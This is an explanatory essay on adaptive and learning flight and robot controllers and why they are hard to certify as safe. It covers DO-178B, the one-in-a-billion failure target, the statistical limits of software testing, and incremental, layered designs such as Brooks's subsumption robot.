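# Building learning control systems in increments and certifying them as safe

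## What is a learning control system, and what does certifying one involve?

A learning control system is a controller that uses a rule to turn measurements from a machine into commands for it, and adjusts that rule with experience while the machine runs. The machine, which control engineers call the plant, may be an aircraft, a robot or a chemical works. Engineers have studied such controllers since the 1950s. From the late 1980s to about 2010, many of them, at NASA, in universities and in industry, worked on the harder problem of showing an aviation regulator that a learning controller is safe. Regulators certify aircraft systems based largely on earlier tests and analyses, and a controller that learns in service may differ from the one its makers tested.

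### The feedback loop

The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* notes start with the example of a household thermostat. The house cools when someone opens a door or the weather turns cold. A sensor measures the temperature, the thermostat compares it with the setting on the dial, and if the house is too cold, the thermostat turns on the furnace. The house is the plant, the thermostat is the controller, and the furnace is the actuator, the device that acts on the plant. The heat from the furnace affects the next measurement, which closes the loop.

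The quantity that drives all this is the error, the desired value minus the measured one. A simple thermostat only switches on and off. Most industrial controllers do something finer, and the commonest, the PID controller, adds up three terms:

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error. The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing. The three constants are the controller's gains, and tuning a controller means finding good values for them. If the gains are too high, the controller repeatedly overcorrects and its commands swing wildly. If they are too low, the controller responds sluggishly, and some plants also become unstable.

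### From fixed gains to neural networks

In a fixed controller, the engineer chooses the gains before operation and they do not change. Engineers can draw on several decades of theory to choose them, including standard graphical methods that show which gains keep the loop stable and roughly how high they can go. But if performance degrades after start-up, the only remedy, according to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, is to stop the system and retune it, which is a poor option in flight.

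The problem arose early in aircraft, because a control surface that barely moves the aircraft at low speed can move it violently at high speed, and one set of gains rarely suits both. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* traces adaptive control to attempts in the 1950s to solve this problem, and adds that a simpler technique, gain scheduling, eventually solved it. Engineers design an ordinary controller, work out a separate set of gains for each of a finite number of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and store the sets in the flight computer, which switches between them as conditions change. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, stresses the practical advantage that the result is a classical controller at any one flight condition, so engineers can test each set of gains by simulation and flight at the condition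 it was meant for.

Jacklin calls gain scheduling partially adaptive. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the term more strictly. It reserves "adaptive" for a system with an active feedback process, which measures its own performance, alters its parameters, and then measures the effect. A computer that looks up settings in a table by airspeed and temperature doesn't qualify, because it changes its behaviour only among responses that someone worked out beforehand. Lecturers at Lund University similarly say that gain scheduling adjusts parameters from direct measurements of the environment, while adaptation adjusts them continuously from the regular measured signals. For example, a thermostat with a winter setting and a summer setting is gain-scheduled, while one that starts heating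 earlier because the house has been losing heat faster since a window broke is adaptive.

The stricter usage is more helpful for certification because it separates controllers whose settings can all be tested in advance from those whose settings do not exist yet.

A neural network controller is usually at the far end of this scale. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a curve, often S-shaped, and sends the result to other neurons. The weights are the adjustable parameters. Engineers like neural networks because, given enough examples of inputs and outputs, they can reproduce a relationship that nobody knows how to write as an equation. However, Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the trained network's structure bears little or no resemblance to the physical process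 it represents, so an inspector cannot trace one to the other.

If its makers train a network during design and then freeze the weights, it is a fixed controller rather than an adaptive one. A system learns in service if its weights or other parameters keep changing after it enters operation. Wilkinson and colleagues further distinguish systems that learn continuously from those that learn only from time to time.

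### How the parameters change

Nearly all learning controllers change their parameters by the same kind of small repeated correction. If w(k) is the value of a parameter, or a whole list of them, at step k, then

w(k+1) = w(k) + Δw

where Δw is a function of some error. In the simplest version Δw is the error multiplied by a constant, the learning gain. Jacklin and colleagues write the rule in this form and note that every learning algorithm suitable for use in operation shares it in one guise or another. The algorithms differ in how they choose the direction and the size of the step.

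An example with invented numbers shows why the learning gain matters. Suppose an autopilot's software assumes that one degree of aileron (the hinged surface near the wingtip that rolls the aircraft) produces a roll of 4 degrees per second, but damage has cut the true figure to 2. The autopilot commands one degree, predicts 4 and measures 2, so the error is −2. With a learning gain of 0.5, the estimate moves to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, approaching the true value. With a learning gain of 2.5, it moves to −1, then 6.5, then −4.75, getting further off each time. An autopilot that relied on the value −1 would move the ailerons the wrong way. So a learning controller has two loops that can become unstable, the ordinary one through the aircraft and the one that updates its estimate.

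The aileron example is a case of indirect adaptation. The controller first builds a model of the plant from the plant's inputs and outputs, a step called system identification, and then calculates its gains or commands as though the model were correct. It learns from the error between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements.

Direct adaptation adjusts the controller's own parameters without using a model of the plant. The designer specifies how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, often as a reference model (a formula for the ideal response), and the adaptation changes the parameters to shrink the tracking error, the difference between the ideal response and the actual one. The controller contains no estimate of the ailerons' current effect on the aircraft.

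Jacklin and colleagues divide the roles of learning along similar lines. In one role, an algorithm identifies a matrix relating control inputs to the aircraft's responses, and a conventional control law uses that matrix. In the other, the algorithm computes commands itself and adds them to those of a fixed PID controller. Their example of the second role is a design for an F-15 fighter in which a neural network supplies extra control inputs to help the pilot after damage or the failure of a control surface. In nearly all cases, they write, a non-adaptive supervisory program oversees the adaptive controller, decides when it runs, and interacts with the crew and other onboard systems.

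### Why engineers wanted them

The strongest case for adaptive flight control is the damaged aircraft. If an aileron stops working, the aeroplane may still be controllable with the remaining surfaces and the engines, but the pilot or the controller has to work out how within seconds. Gain scheduling cannot do this because, as Jacklin explains, its table would need an entry for every upset, every degree of control-surface failure and every extent of damage to the airframe or engines, and there are infinitely many. It is more practical to keep the controller's structure fixed and let it adjust its parameters to the aircraft's current condition.

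Other applications were similar. A robot arm handles loads of unknown mass, and a spacecraft's dynamics change when it docks with another. There was also a performance argument for using adaptation on aircraft without faults. The designer of a fixed controller has to leave margin for everything uncertain about the plant, so the controller is a compromise across many conditions and ideal in few of them. Wilkinson and colleagues say that adaptation partly removes this trade-off.

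Engineers on the NASA side were fairly cautious about learning control systems. Jacklin reports that accepted good practice is to use a classical design wherever one performs acceptably, and Jacklin and colleagues complain that people sometimes propose learning systems where less exotic technology would work better. The engineers also had reason for caution in the certification record, since by 2008, after some fifty years of research, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that adaptive systems had served well in industrial plants and missile guidance but had still not been used in civil aviation.

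### What "intelligent control" meant

Much of the literature from this period is labeled intelligent control or intelligent systems, terms that covered much besides learning. The FAA's 1994 handbook chapter on artificial intelligence in aircraft is mainly about expert systems, which apply a store of rules to automate procedures people already know. Expert systems were used in aviation to advise human decision-makers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe adaptive systems, including neural networks, as the next wave.

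Harper, then a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, gives a robotics perspective in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (October 2000). He contrasts a "classic" artificial intelligence of symbols and logical inference with a "modern" one of machines that act in a particular environment through adaptive control. His laboratory worked on neural network controllers, swarms, and behaviour-based robots. A behaviour-based robot has no central planner. It runs several simple routines side by side, such as steering away from obstacles or following a wall. Each routine links sensors to motors, and the robot's overall behaviour results from their interaction. The laboratory hoped that simpler parts would also be more reliable. Such a robot need not learn, but, as with a learning robot, no one has written down its overall behaviour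 in one place for an assessor to check.

Harper was replying to an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. One of them, Ken Frith, had asked how anyone could vouch for the safety of a system that keeps learning and rewriting itself. Harper passed on advice for people who had to deliver a product at the time. They should redesign the system without the AI. If the customer would not allow that, they should isolate the AI behind conventional components that could constrain it, and if that was also impossible, they should withdraw from the project.

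### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use. A heating system that is required to keep the hall at 20 degrees, and does so perfectly while the bedrooms stay too cold, passes verification but fails validation. Jacklin uses "validation" slightly differently, for the final testing of software against its requirements, but he describes the same problem. Developers can prove that a program does exactly what they designed it to do and then find that they specified the wrong thing. He names incomplete or badly defined requirements as the most common reason for failure at this stage. Such failures are expensive because the whole cycle of design, verification and integration has to start again.

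Harper makes a related point about formal methods, which use mathematical logic to check that a program meets its specification. The specification is an axiom in such a proof, so the proof cannot show that the specification is a good one.

Certification is the regulator's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety rules for its use. The FAA regulates software in American civil aircraft, and during most of this period the governing text was DO-178B, guidance published in 1992 by RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. DO-178C has since replaced it. In principle, a developer could offer the FAA another means of compliance, but Jacklin explains that no one had defined what that might be, so in practice the industry treated the guidance as a set of requirements.

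DO-178B describes a process for developing software, and the developer must show, largely through documents, that they followed it. The standard contains no test that a program must pass. The developer writes plans for development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of versions), quality assurance and the certification itself, and sets standards for requirements, design and code. The requirements must be specific enough to test, with figures for such things as accuracy and timing, and another document traces them through the design. In a safety assessment, the developer lists the ways the software can fail and ranks them by severity. The developer also supplies the source and executable code, the test cases and their results, the problem reports, records of all the above, and a closing summary of what they accomplished.

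Jacklin summarizes the guidance in a table of 25 such items and marks six of them, mostly about requirements and verification, as harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for ordinary software.

DO-178B has no measure of how good the required documents must be, such as whether a verification plan is adequate or a set of test cases sufficient. The FAA and a designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the FAA authorises to examine compliance on its behalf, judge this instead. They can compare a submission for a conventional autopilot with many earlier ones, but they had no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to use for comparison. A developer could therefore produce every required document and still not know whether the evidence would be sufficient.

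### Where the figure of one in a billion comes from

Aviation has a number for how safe is safe enough, and it comes up constantly in debates about learning controllers. The probability of a catastrophic failure condition should be no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The short and surprisingly rough derivation appears in *System Design and Analysis*, advisory material from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the body through which European regulators then coordinated their rules.

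Historically, the JAA reasoned, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million hours of flight, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse than that, so all system failures together may cause a serious accident at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can check this total, however, until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft together. To get round the difficulty the JAA assumed ("arbitrarily", as it says itself) that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and shared the allowance equally among them:

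10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

The current American text, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the numbers to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s and keeps them unchanged, on the ground that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. This wording is consistent with the numerical limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, in which a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average. A hundred such conditions would produce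 an average of nine accidents.

The FAA does not treat the number as a goal or an expectation for the accident rate. Meeting the number on paper is not enough for the FAA if experience shows that the failure can happen, or if any single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic.

The number also does not apply directly to software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit board wears out, but the JAA considered it infeasible to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in a program after design and testing. It therefore referred developers to DO-178 (then in an earlier edition), which requires more scrutiny the more severe the failure that the software could cause. For a flight controller that could crash the aircraft, a certifier receives a probability for the hardware and a record of how the developer produced the software. Neither kind of evidence was designed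 for a program that keeps changing its own parameters after delivery.

### Layers, stages and changes

Most engineers tried to certify learning controllers in increments rather than all at once. An increment is one separately assured step in building a system, but the word covers three different things.

A layer is a function added on top of functions that have already been assured. For example, the builders of a mobile robot might first get it to avoid obstacles reliably, and only then add a layer that steers it towards a goal.

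Each stage lets the same system operate in a wider range of conditions. Jacklin describes the usual stages for a flight controller. Testing begins in desktop simulation, moves to simulations with more realistic aerodynamics, and then adds the actual flight computer and other hardware in the loop. A test pilot may then fly the controller in a moving-cockpit simulator, and the last stage is flight in the aircraft itself.

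A change is an alteration to an already assured system. When a manufacturer modifies a certificated aeroplane, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the modification affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a simple statement that the existing assessment still holds or, for a major redesign, a new plan for showing compliance.

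## Why is a system that changes in operation hard to certify?

The makers of an ordinary flight controller finish it before a regulator certifies it. Its configuration will not change in service and, errors aside, they know how it will behave. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), points out that an adaptive controller has no final configuration and that its behaviour is not fully known. It changes how it behaves in flight in response to conditions that nobody fully knows beforehand, and the standards of the time had no provisions for assuring an unpredictable system.

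The program code usually stays the same while the weights or gains change. If each aircraft keeps what it learns, two that left the factory with identical software could respond differently to the same gust a year later.

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, attributes the conflict with DO-178B to how the standard treats requirements. The developer must specify completely what the software should do and then show that it does exactly that. The requirements for a fully adaptive system are deliberately incomplete, because the system will learn some of its behaviour in flight. Rushby therefore sees no clear way for such a system to comply. He proposes that developers instead argue for its safety directly, in a safety case.

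### Six items that are harder for adaptive software

Jacklin marked six of the 25 items as harder for adaptive software: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the life-cycle data.

Engineers usually state the performance requirements of a fixed controller as margins. The gain margin is how far the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. Both are valid only while the controller's gains stay fixed, so a margin calculated for an adaptive controller at one moment may be out of date after the next update. In 2008, engineers had no other agreed way to measure how far such a controller was from instability.

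The software requirements are harder because, in Jacklin's view, developers know only roughly what they want the controller to do. They may not have decided whether it runs all the time or only when the pilot switches it on, which could affect the severity of its safety category. Jacklin's example is a Cirrus light aircraft whose autopilot has a wing-levelling button that can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. This recovery function was certified as part of the autopilot, a tool for the pilot, and not as an automatic adaptive controller. A narrow, well-defined recovery function can therefore be certified, but this example does not show that a regulator would accept a controller that learns.

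The verification plan has to show that the learning algorithm finds the right parameter values soon enough. Jacklin calls this the crux, since the rest of an adaptive controller is ordinary software that existing methods can verify. But the right values may not be unique. A neuron with six inputs has six weights, and determining them takes six independent observations. If two of the inputs come from accelerometers that give the same reading, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so any two weights with that sum fit equally well. An inspector then has no single correct set of weights to compare with the learned ones.

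Noise makes this worse when the controller is flying well. The inputs then barely change from one step to the next, so the algorithm may start fitting its weights to random sensor errors, which makes the weights drift. Stability proofs and simulation each address part of the problem, but a proof that learning will settle does not show how long it will take, and simulations cannot cover every combination of conditions.

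DO-178B also calls for developers to define test cases before they write any code, with a reason for each test point, step-by-step instructions and criteria for passing. Developers of adaptive controllers mostly found workable learning gains by trial and error in simulation, so they had no values to specify in advance. A criterion such as "the weights must come within 5% of their true values" is not useful if the true values are unknown or not unique.

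The last two items result partly from the others. The certification plan explains to the FAA how the developer intends to comply, which is hard to write without settled procedures for design and testing. Life-cycle data are the records of the development. Jacklin describes an engineer who analyses a proposed controller, goes straight to desktop simulation and tries fixes until one works. The engineer documents only the version that worked, so the record of the failed attempts is lost. This happens with ordinary controllers too, but adaptive ones are more complex and need more trial and error.

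The count of "six of 25" doesn't measure how much extra work is involved, because Jacklin compiled the list himself, merging related topics, and made his own judgment on each. The table also omits at least one serious difficulty that he discusses. DO-178B advises redundancy for safety-critical software, preferably two systems that calculate the same thing by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two different learning controllers could bring an aircraft to the same final state by different routes, and they would disagree along the way even if neither had a fault.

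### Could existing methods satisfy DO-178B anyway?

Some developers of airborne software thought that the methods already used for non-adaptive software could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B for adaptive software too. Jacklin reports this argument, citing a talk by Santhanam at a 2005 NASA and FAA software conference. Jacklin concedes that a developer can produce all the documents, but still objects that there is no earlier approval to judge them against.

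This reply is weaker than it looks, because the first approval would begin to supply the missing precedent. Rushby's objection is harder to answer, but whether it defeats the developers' argument depends on what the requirements describe. The developers are right about requirements for the learning rule, which they can specify completely (for this error, change the weight by this amount), trace through the code and test like any other calculation. But passengers depend on how the aircraft handles, and nobody can completely specify how it will handle after the rule has run for ten minutes on a wing with unknown damage.

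### How much testing would be enough?

Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that running software and counting its failures cannot establish the reliability aviation requires, even if the software never changes. Engineers therefore cannot just test a learning controller this way instead of asking what its weights should be.

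Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and chance enters because nobody knows when the aircraft will feed the program an input that triggers one. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, λ, so the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a program at or above that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of managing it:

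e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 340,000 years, and a single failure during that time would make it longer. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated a slightly different quantity, the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. It came to more than a million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies, and they remark that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

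Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

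t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To get even odds on a billion hours, an observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Starting with a favourable opinion of the program improves the odds, but at these levels the result depends almost entirely on that opinion. A tester who runs the program for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure essentially has to believe the claim before starting.

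Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment with six programs to test whether engineers could fix faults as they find them and then extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend line and extended it to the level that a flight controller handling ten inputs a second would need. The line reached that level after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures generously assume that a trend seen over half a dozen faults continues perfectly while the probability of failure falls by eleven more powers of ten.

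Progress is this slow because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because separately written versions of a program cannot be assumed to fail independently. If three teams' versions each failed once in a million executions, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a million million. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Measuring how often versions fail together, at the rates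 that matter, would again take hundreds of thousands of years.

### What happens to the earlier hours after a change?

None of this so far is specific to learning. Regulators accept conventional flight software without a measured failure rate, relying on records of how the developer built it and on long experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such experience supports very strong claims. If a development method has met its reliability target in all of n earlier projects, and we had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. For adaptive flight control in civil aviation, n was zero, so the formula gives one half, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

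While a program stays the same, each flight without a failure adds a little evidence that it is reliable, and after some years in a large fleet that evidence is strong. A change interrupts this. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a programmer who repairs a fault and may introduce a worse one. There is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, so the hours flown before it do not show that the repaired program is even as reliable as the old one. The only way they see to regain confidence in the program is to run the new version for a long time and watch for failures caused by the repair.

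A controller that learns in service changes its behaviour many times a minute, and no programmer reviews each change. In a footnote on the general problem, Butler and Finelli say that if the probability of failure varies with time, testers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission, starting the system each time in a state typical of that point. They add that nobody should expect this analysis to be tractable if it is already intractable for a constant probability.

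Evidence from earlier flights can still count after a controller's weights change. If the controller returns to the same initial weights before each flight, every flight is a new trial of the same design, including its learning rule. The flight hours then add up, though, as with any fixed design, too slowly to establish safety on their own. If the controller carries its weights over from one flight to the next, the thousandth flight starts with weights that no earlier flight started with, and hours on one aircraft may be weak evidence about another. Even with resetting, thousands of uneventful flights hardly test the learning needed after a wing is damaged.

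Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their paper from twenty years earlier still valid. Cheap, fast computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether the program that decides what counts as a failure can be trusted. They also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not a fixed figure such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as some readers had thought. They rejected other readers' conclusion that, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right to certify software without trying to. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should do when expensive analyses of this kind are "so often wrong".

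### The mailing-list debate of 2000

Working engineers had the same argument, in blunter terms, on the University of York's safety-critical systems mailing list between about 29 September and 2 October 2000. Ken Frith started it by asking about systems that keep learning. In his message, which Harper quotes, Frith wrote that the thought of applying formal proofs to intelligent systems left him cold.

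Frith himself, Neil Hudson, Mike Ellims and Peter Ladkin gave the advice to remove the AI, isolate it or withdraw. They wanted engineers to base any isolation on an ordinary hazard analysis of the whole system. Ladkin justified withdrawing by citing the British Computing Society's code of practice, which he read as giving engineers a positive duty to tell a customer when the state of the art cannot deliver what the customer wants. If every safety analyst followed such a code, the customer would find nobody to take the job and would have to "give up, or face jail".

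Nancy Leveson described riding in a car at a demonstration of an automated highway system. On a straight stretch of road closed to other traffic, the car suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. A shadow about four inches wide had caused an error in the vision system. When the passengers asked what would happen in a tunnel or under a bridge, they learned that the developers had not tackled that yet. Leveson sat on the committee that later recommended ending the programme.

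Her story is good evidence that a demonstration under easy conditions proves little, but it shows little about learning, because nothing in it suggests that the car was learning. Harper guesses that the car used a conventional symbolic model of its surroundings and could not update it fast enough. Most of the advice likewise concerned AI in general. Harper also limited the advice to products for immediate use, and thought research prototypes acceptable if their builders kept them well away from the public.

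Ellims wrote that embedded software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world, so its errors should be judged by their effect on the system as a whole. This view fits the isolation option well. If he is right, an engineer might make a learning component safe enough by limiting what its outputs can do, without first understanding everything it has learned.

### Do formal methods check the wrong thing?

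Harper offers his own explanation for why nobody on the list could answer Frith. He divides the knowledge behind any engineered system into two parts, using names he admits are makeshift. "Design science" covers writing down a solution and refining that description into a working program without introducing mistakes, while "natural science" covers predicting what happens in the world. Formal methods belong to design science, so engineers can use them to define a system but not to decide which system to define. He argues that intelligence is a property of behaviour, not structure, so checking descriptions cannot establish whether an intelligent system will behave safely.

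He illustrates the imbalance with a paper by Leveson and colleagues on specifying TCAS II, a system that warns airliners of possible collisions. The paper has about five pages on how aircraft avoid collisions and about twenty on the specification language. He acknowledges that this is a crude measure.

Harper concludes that certifiers should not ask for the same kind of proof in both domains. A proof that a program matches its specification holds permanently for that version. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says that a theory about the world survives only until a test contradicts it. Such a theory can still be good enough to build on. The control laws of airliners, for example, rely on Newton's mechanics, which has been tested for over three centuries. Harper leaves open how many tests a theory of intelligent behaviour would have to survive, which is a large gap in his proposal.

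Littlewood and Strigini independently support his central claim, writing that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. They add that engineers in other fields allow for this mismatch by making a part stronger than the calculation requires, but that software has no obvious equivalent of extra strength.

The contrast between structure and behaviour is overdrawn, because formal methods can also check behaviour if somebody has described the surroundings mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini give examples of behaviour that can be proved from a design, such as that it never deadlocks, or that it produces a certain output only when two modules agree. A stability proof likewise covers the controller together with a model of the aircraft, and Harper himself considers such proofs the most promising foundation for the robots he favours.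 But formal methods cannot check that the mathematical description is true. This matters more for an adaptive controller than for a fixed one, because an adaptive controller is meant to cope when the aircraft no longer matches the description.

Harper's main example of a correct design failing in real conditions is the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. By his account, which he wrote partly from memory, the crew had wrong information about the wind and landed the aircraft too fast and with its wings tilted. The wings were still producing lift, so the aircraft's weight did not settle evenly on its wheels. The wheel brakes and the spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) would operate only once the wheels carried the weight, and by then too little runway remained. Harper sees no flaw in this logic, since braking on unevenly loaded wheels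 could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. One could equally say that the designers chose a poor test for whether an aircraft has landed. Either way, proving that the software met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

Harper also found that the figure of one in a billion assumes aircraft systems cause only a tenth of serious accidents, with the rest due to human error, weather and other causes. According to Harper, this makes sense if a pilot handles everything between the aircraft and its surroundings, and the systems merely carry out the pilot's commands. A controller that decides for itself how to fly a damaged aircraft takes over part of the pilot's work, so some accidents previously attributed to people and weather would now be attributed to the system. Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever claim 10⁻⁹ per hour for such behaviour.

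## Why build such a system in increments?

If nobody can test a finished learning controller thoroughly enough, engineers can try to carry confidence over from a simpler system that they have already shown to be safe. The argument has the form of mathematical induction:

1. The first version of the system is safe.
2. Each step from one version to the next is small enough to examine.
3. Each step preserves what engineers showed about the version before it.
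4. So the final version is safe.

If the initial system is safe and every step preserves safety, the final system is safe, however large the steps are. The steps have to be small because otherwise nobody could check whether each one preserves safety.

Showing that the first version is safe takes the same kinds of evidence as for any other system, but the evidence is easier to get because the first version does so little. A controller that only stops a robot when something is in front of it has few behaviours to test. The size of a later step depends less on the number of lines of code than on how many existing signals the new part can alter, and an examiner should be able to list those signals. The hardest premise to support is that each addition keeps the system safe, because this needs evidence about the old and new parts running together, which tests of the new part alone cannot supply.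 "Safe" must also cover the same hazards and surroundings at every step, or the evidence from separate steps cannot be combined to show that the final system is safe.

Building in increments has three benefits. First, faults are easier to locate. If a robot ran well on Monday and starts hitting chairs after an addition on Tuesday, the fault is probably in the addition or its connections to the rest. In a robot assembled all at once, it could be anywhere. Second, engineers always have a working version to go back to. Third, the evidence gathered for earlier versions still counts, which is usually not true after a system is changed. Only the third benefit depends on preservation, so building in increments is sensible even for engineers who make no claims about safety.

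### Brooks's layered robot

The clearest example is a mobile robot with a ring of twelve sonar sensors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Brooks (1986) described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. Other laboratories usually divided a robot's software by function, into sensing, modelling the world, planning, carrying out the plan and driving the motors. Each stage passed information to the next, so the robot could not move until its builders had made some version of every stage, and a later change to one stage could force changes to its neighbours.

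Brooks divided the software by behaviour instead. He listed eight "levels of competence", starting with avoiding contact with objects, then wandering, exploring and making maps, and ending with reasoning about how objects behave. His method was to build a complete control system for the lowest level, debug it thoroughly and never alter it again. The next layer, added on top, can read the lower layer's data and replace some of its signals, while the lower layer keeps running as before. He called this a subsumption architecture.

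In the avoidance layer, the software treats every object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away. Each force falls with the square of the distance, and the software adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, a module called Runaway turns the robot and drives it away. Another module, Collide, halts the robot if something is directly ahead. With only this layer running, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

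The second layer makes the robot wander. One module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another, called Avoid, bends that heading away from obstacles. Each command from Avoid replaces Runaway's commands for a set time, which Brooks called suppression. The third layer gives the robot a goal. It looks for a corridor of free space and replaces the random headings sent to Avoid with headings towards the far end. When people walked in front of the robot, it took a detour but still reached its destination. Once close enough, it went back to wandering.

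A higher layer can suppress a lower one only by sending replacement signals. If the higher layer crashes and sends nothing, the lower layer takes over again, and the robot becomes less capable but still behaves sensibly. This protects well against a layer that stops, but not against one that keeps sending bad commands, because those continue to replace the lower layer's good ones.

Brooks reported that the robot had run for several hours without hitting anything, though he added that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly. He expected that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room could cause a collision. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, five hours without a collision would give an even chance of five more without one. Brooks wanted a robot that was robust and easy to build and test, and he did not offer these hours as a safety argument.

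### What did the lower layer still do?

Brooks's rule that a finished layer is never altered applies to its code, but the layer's effect on the robot can still change a good deal when another layer is added. Once the wandering layer is running, its new Avoid module replaces Runaway whenever there is a heading to follow. Avoid then does much of the steering around obstacles, and earlier tests of Runaway are not evidence of how well Avoid does it.

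By contrast, none of the added modules that Brooks describes replaces Collide's halt signal, so an engineer could argue that the robot will stop before it drives into something ahead, whatever the upper layers command. This claim is narrower than "the robot avoids objects", but it still holds after each addition. It does depend on the sonar, which can miss things. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, notes that robots of this kind sometimes hit obstacles because a smooth surface reflects the sound away like a mirror.

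Brooks defines each level of competence to include all the earlier ones, so a robot that bumps into things while wandering has not reached the wandering level. This definition makes preserving the earlier competences a requirement, but somebody still has to show that each layer as built meets it.

### Connell's can-collecting robot

Jonathan Connell, at the same MIT laboratory, took the approach further than anyone else. He began with an arm that found objects and picked them up using 15 independent behaviours on eight small processors, described in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988). *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) described the whole robot, Herbert, which had more than 40 behaviours on 24 processors. Herbert located drink cans with a laser rangefinder, collected them with the arm, and carried them home using a compass and proximity sensors.

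Accounts of how well Herbert worked differ. Harper reports that nobody had simplified the office for the robot, that it avoided people who wandered in and out, and that you could hand it an empty can to take away. He considered it the most sophisticated achievement of subsumption up to 2000. Gat, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls the robot impressive but very unreliable, with no record of it completing a can retrieval flawlessly. The two accounts are compatible if the robot was better at avoiding people than at finishing its errand. Neither gives a count of trials and failures, so it is hard to say more. Gat had built robots on a competing design, but concedes that Herbert attempted a much harder task than his own robots did.

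Collecting cans also creates a problem for the step-by-step argument that is unrelated to reliability. Brooks's lowest level of competence is avoiding contact with objects, but a robot that picks up cans has to touch them. The builder must weaken the original claim to something like "the robot touches nothing except a can it is collecting". The old tests cannot establish this new claim, because they never showed that the robot can tell a can from the hand holding it.

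### Designing the controller from the proof

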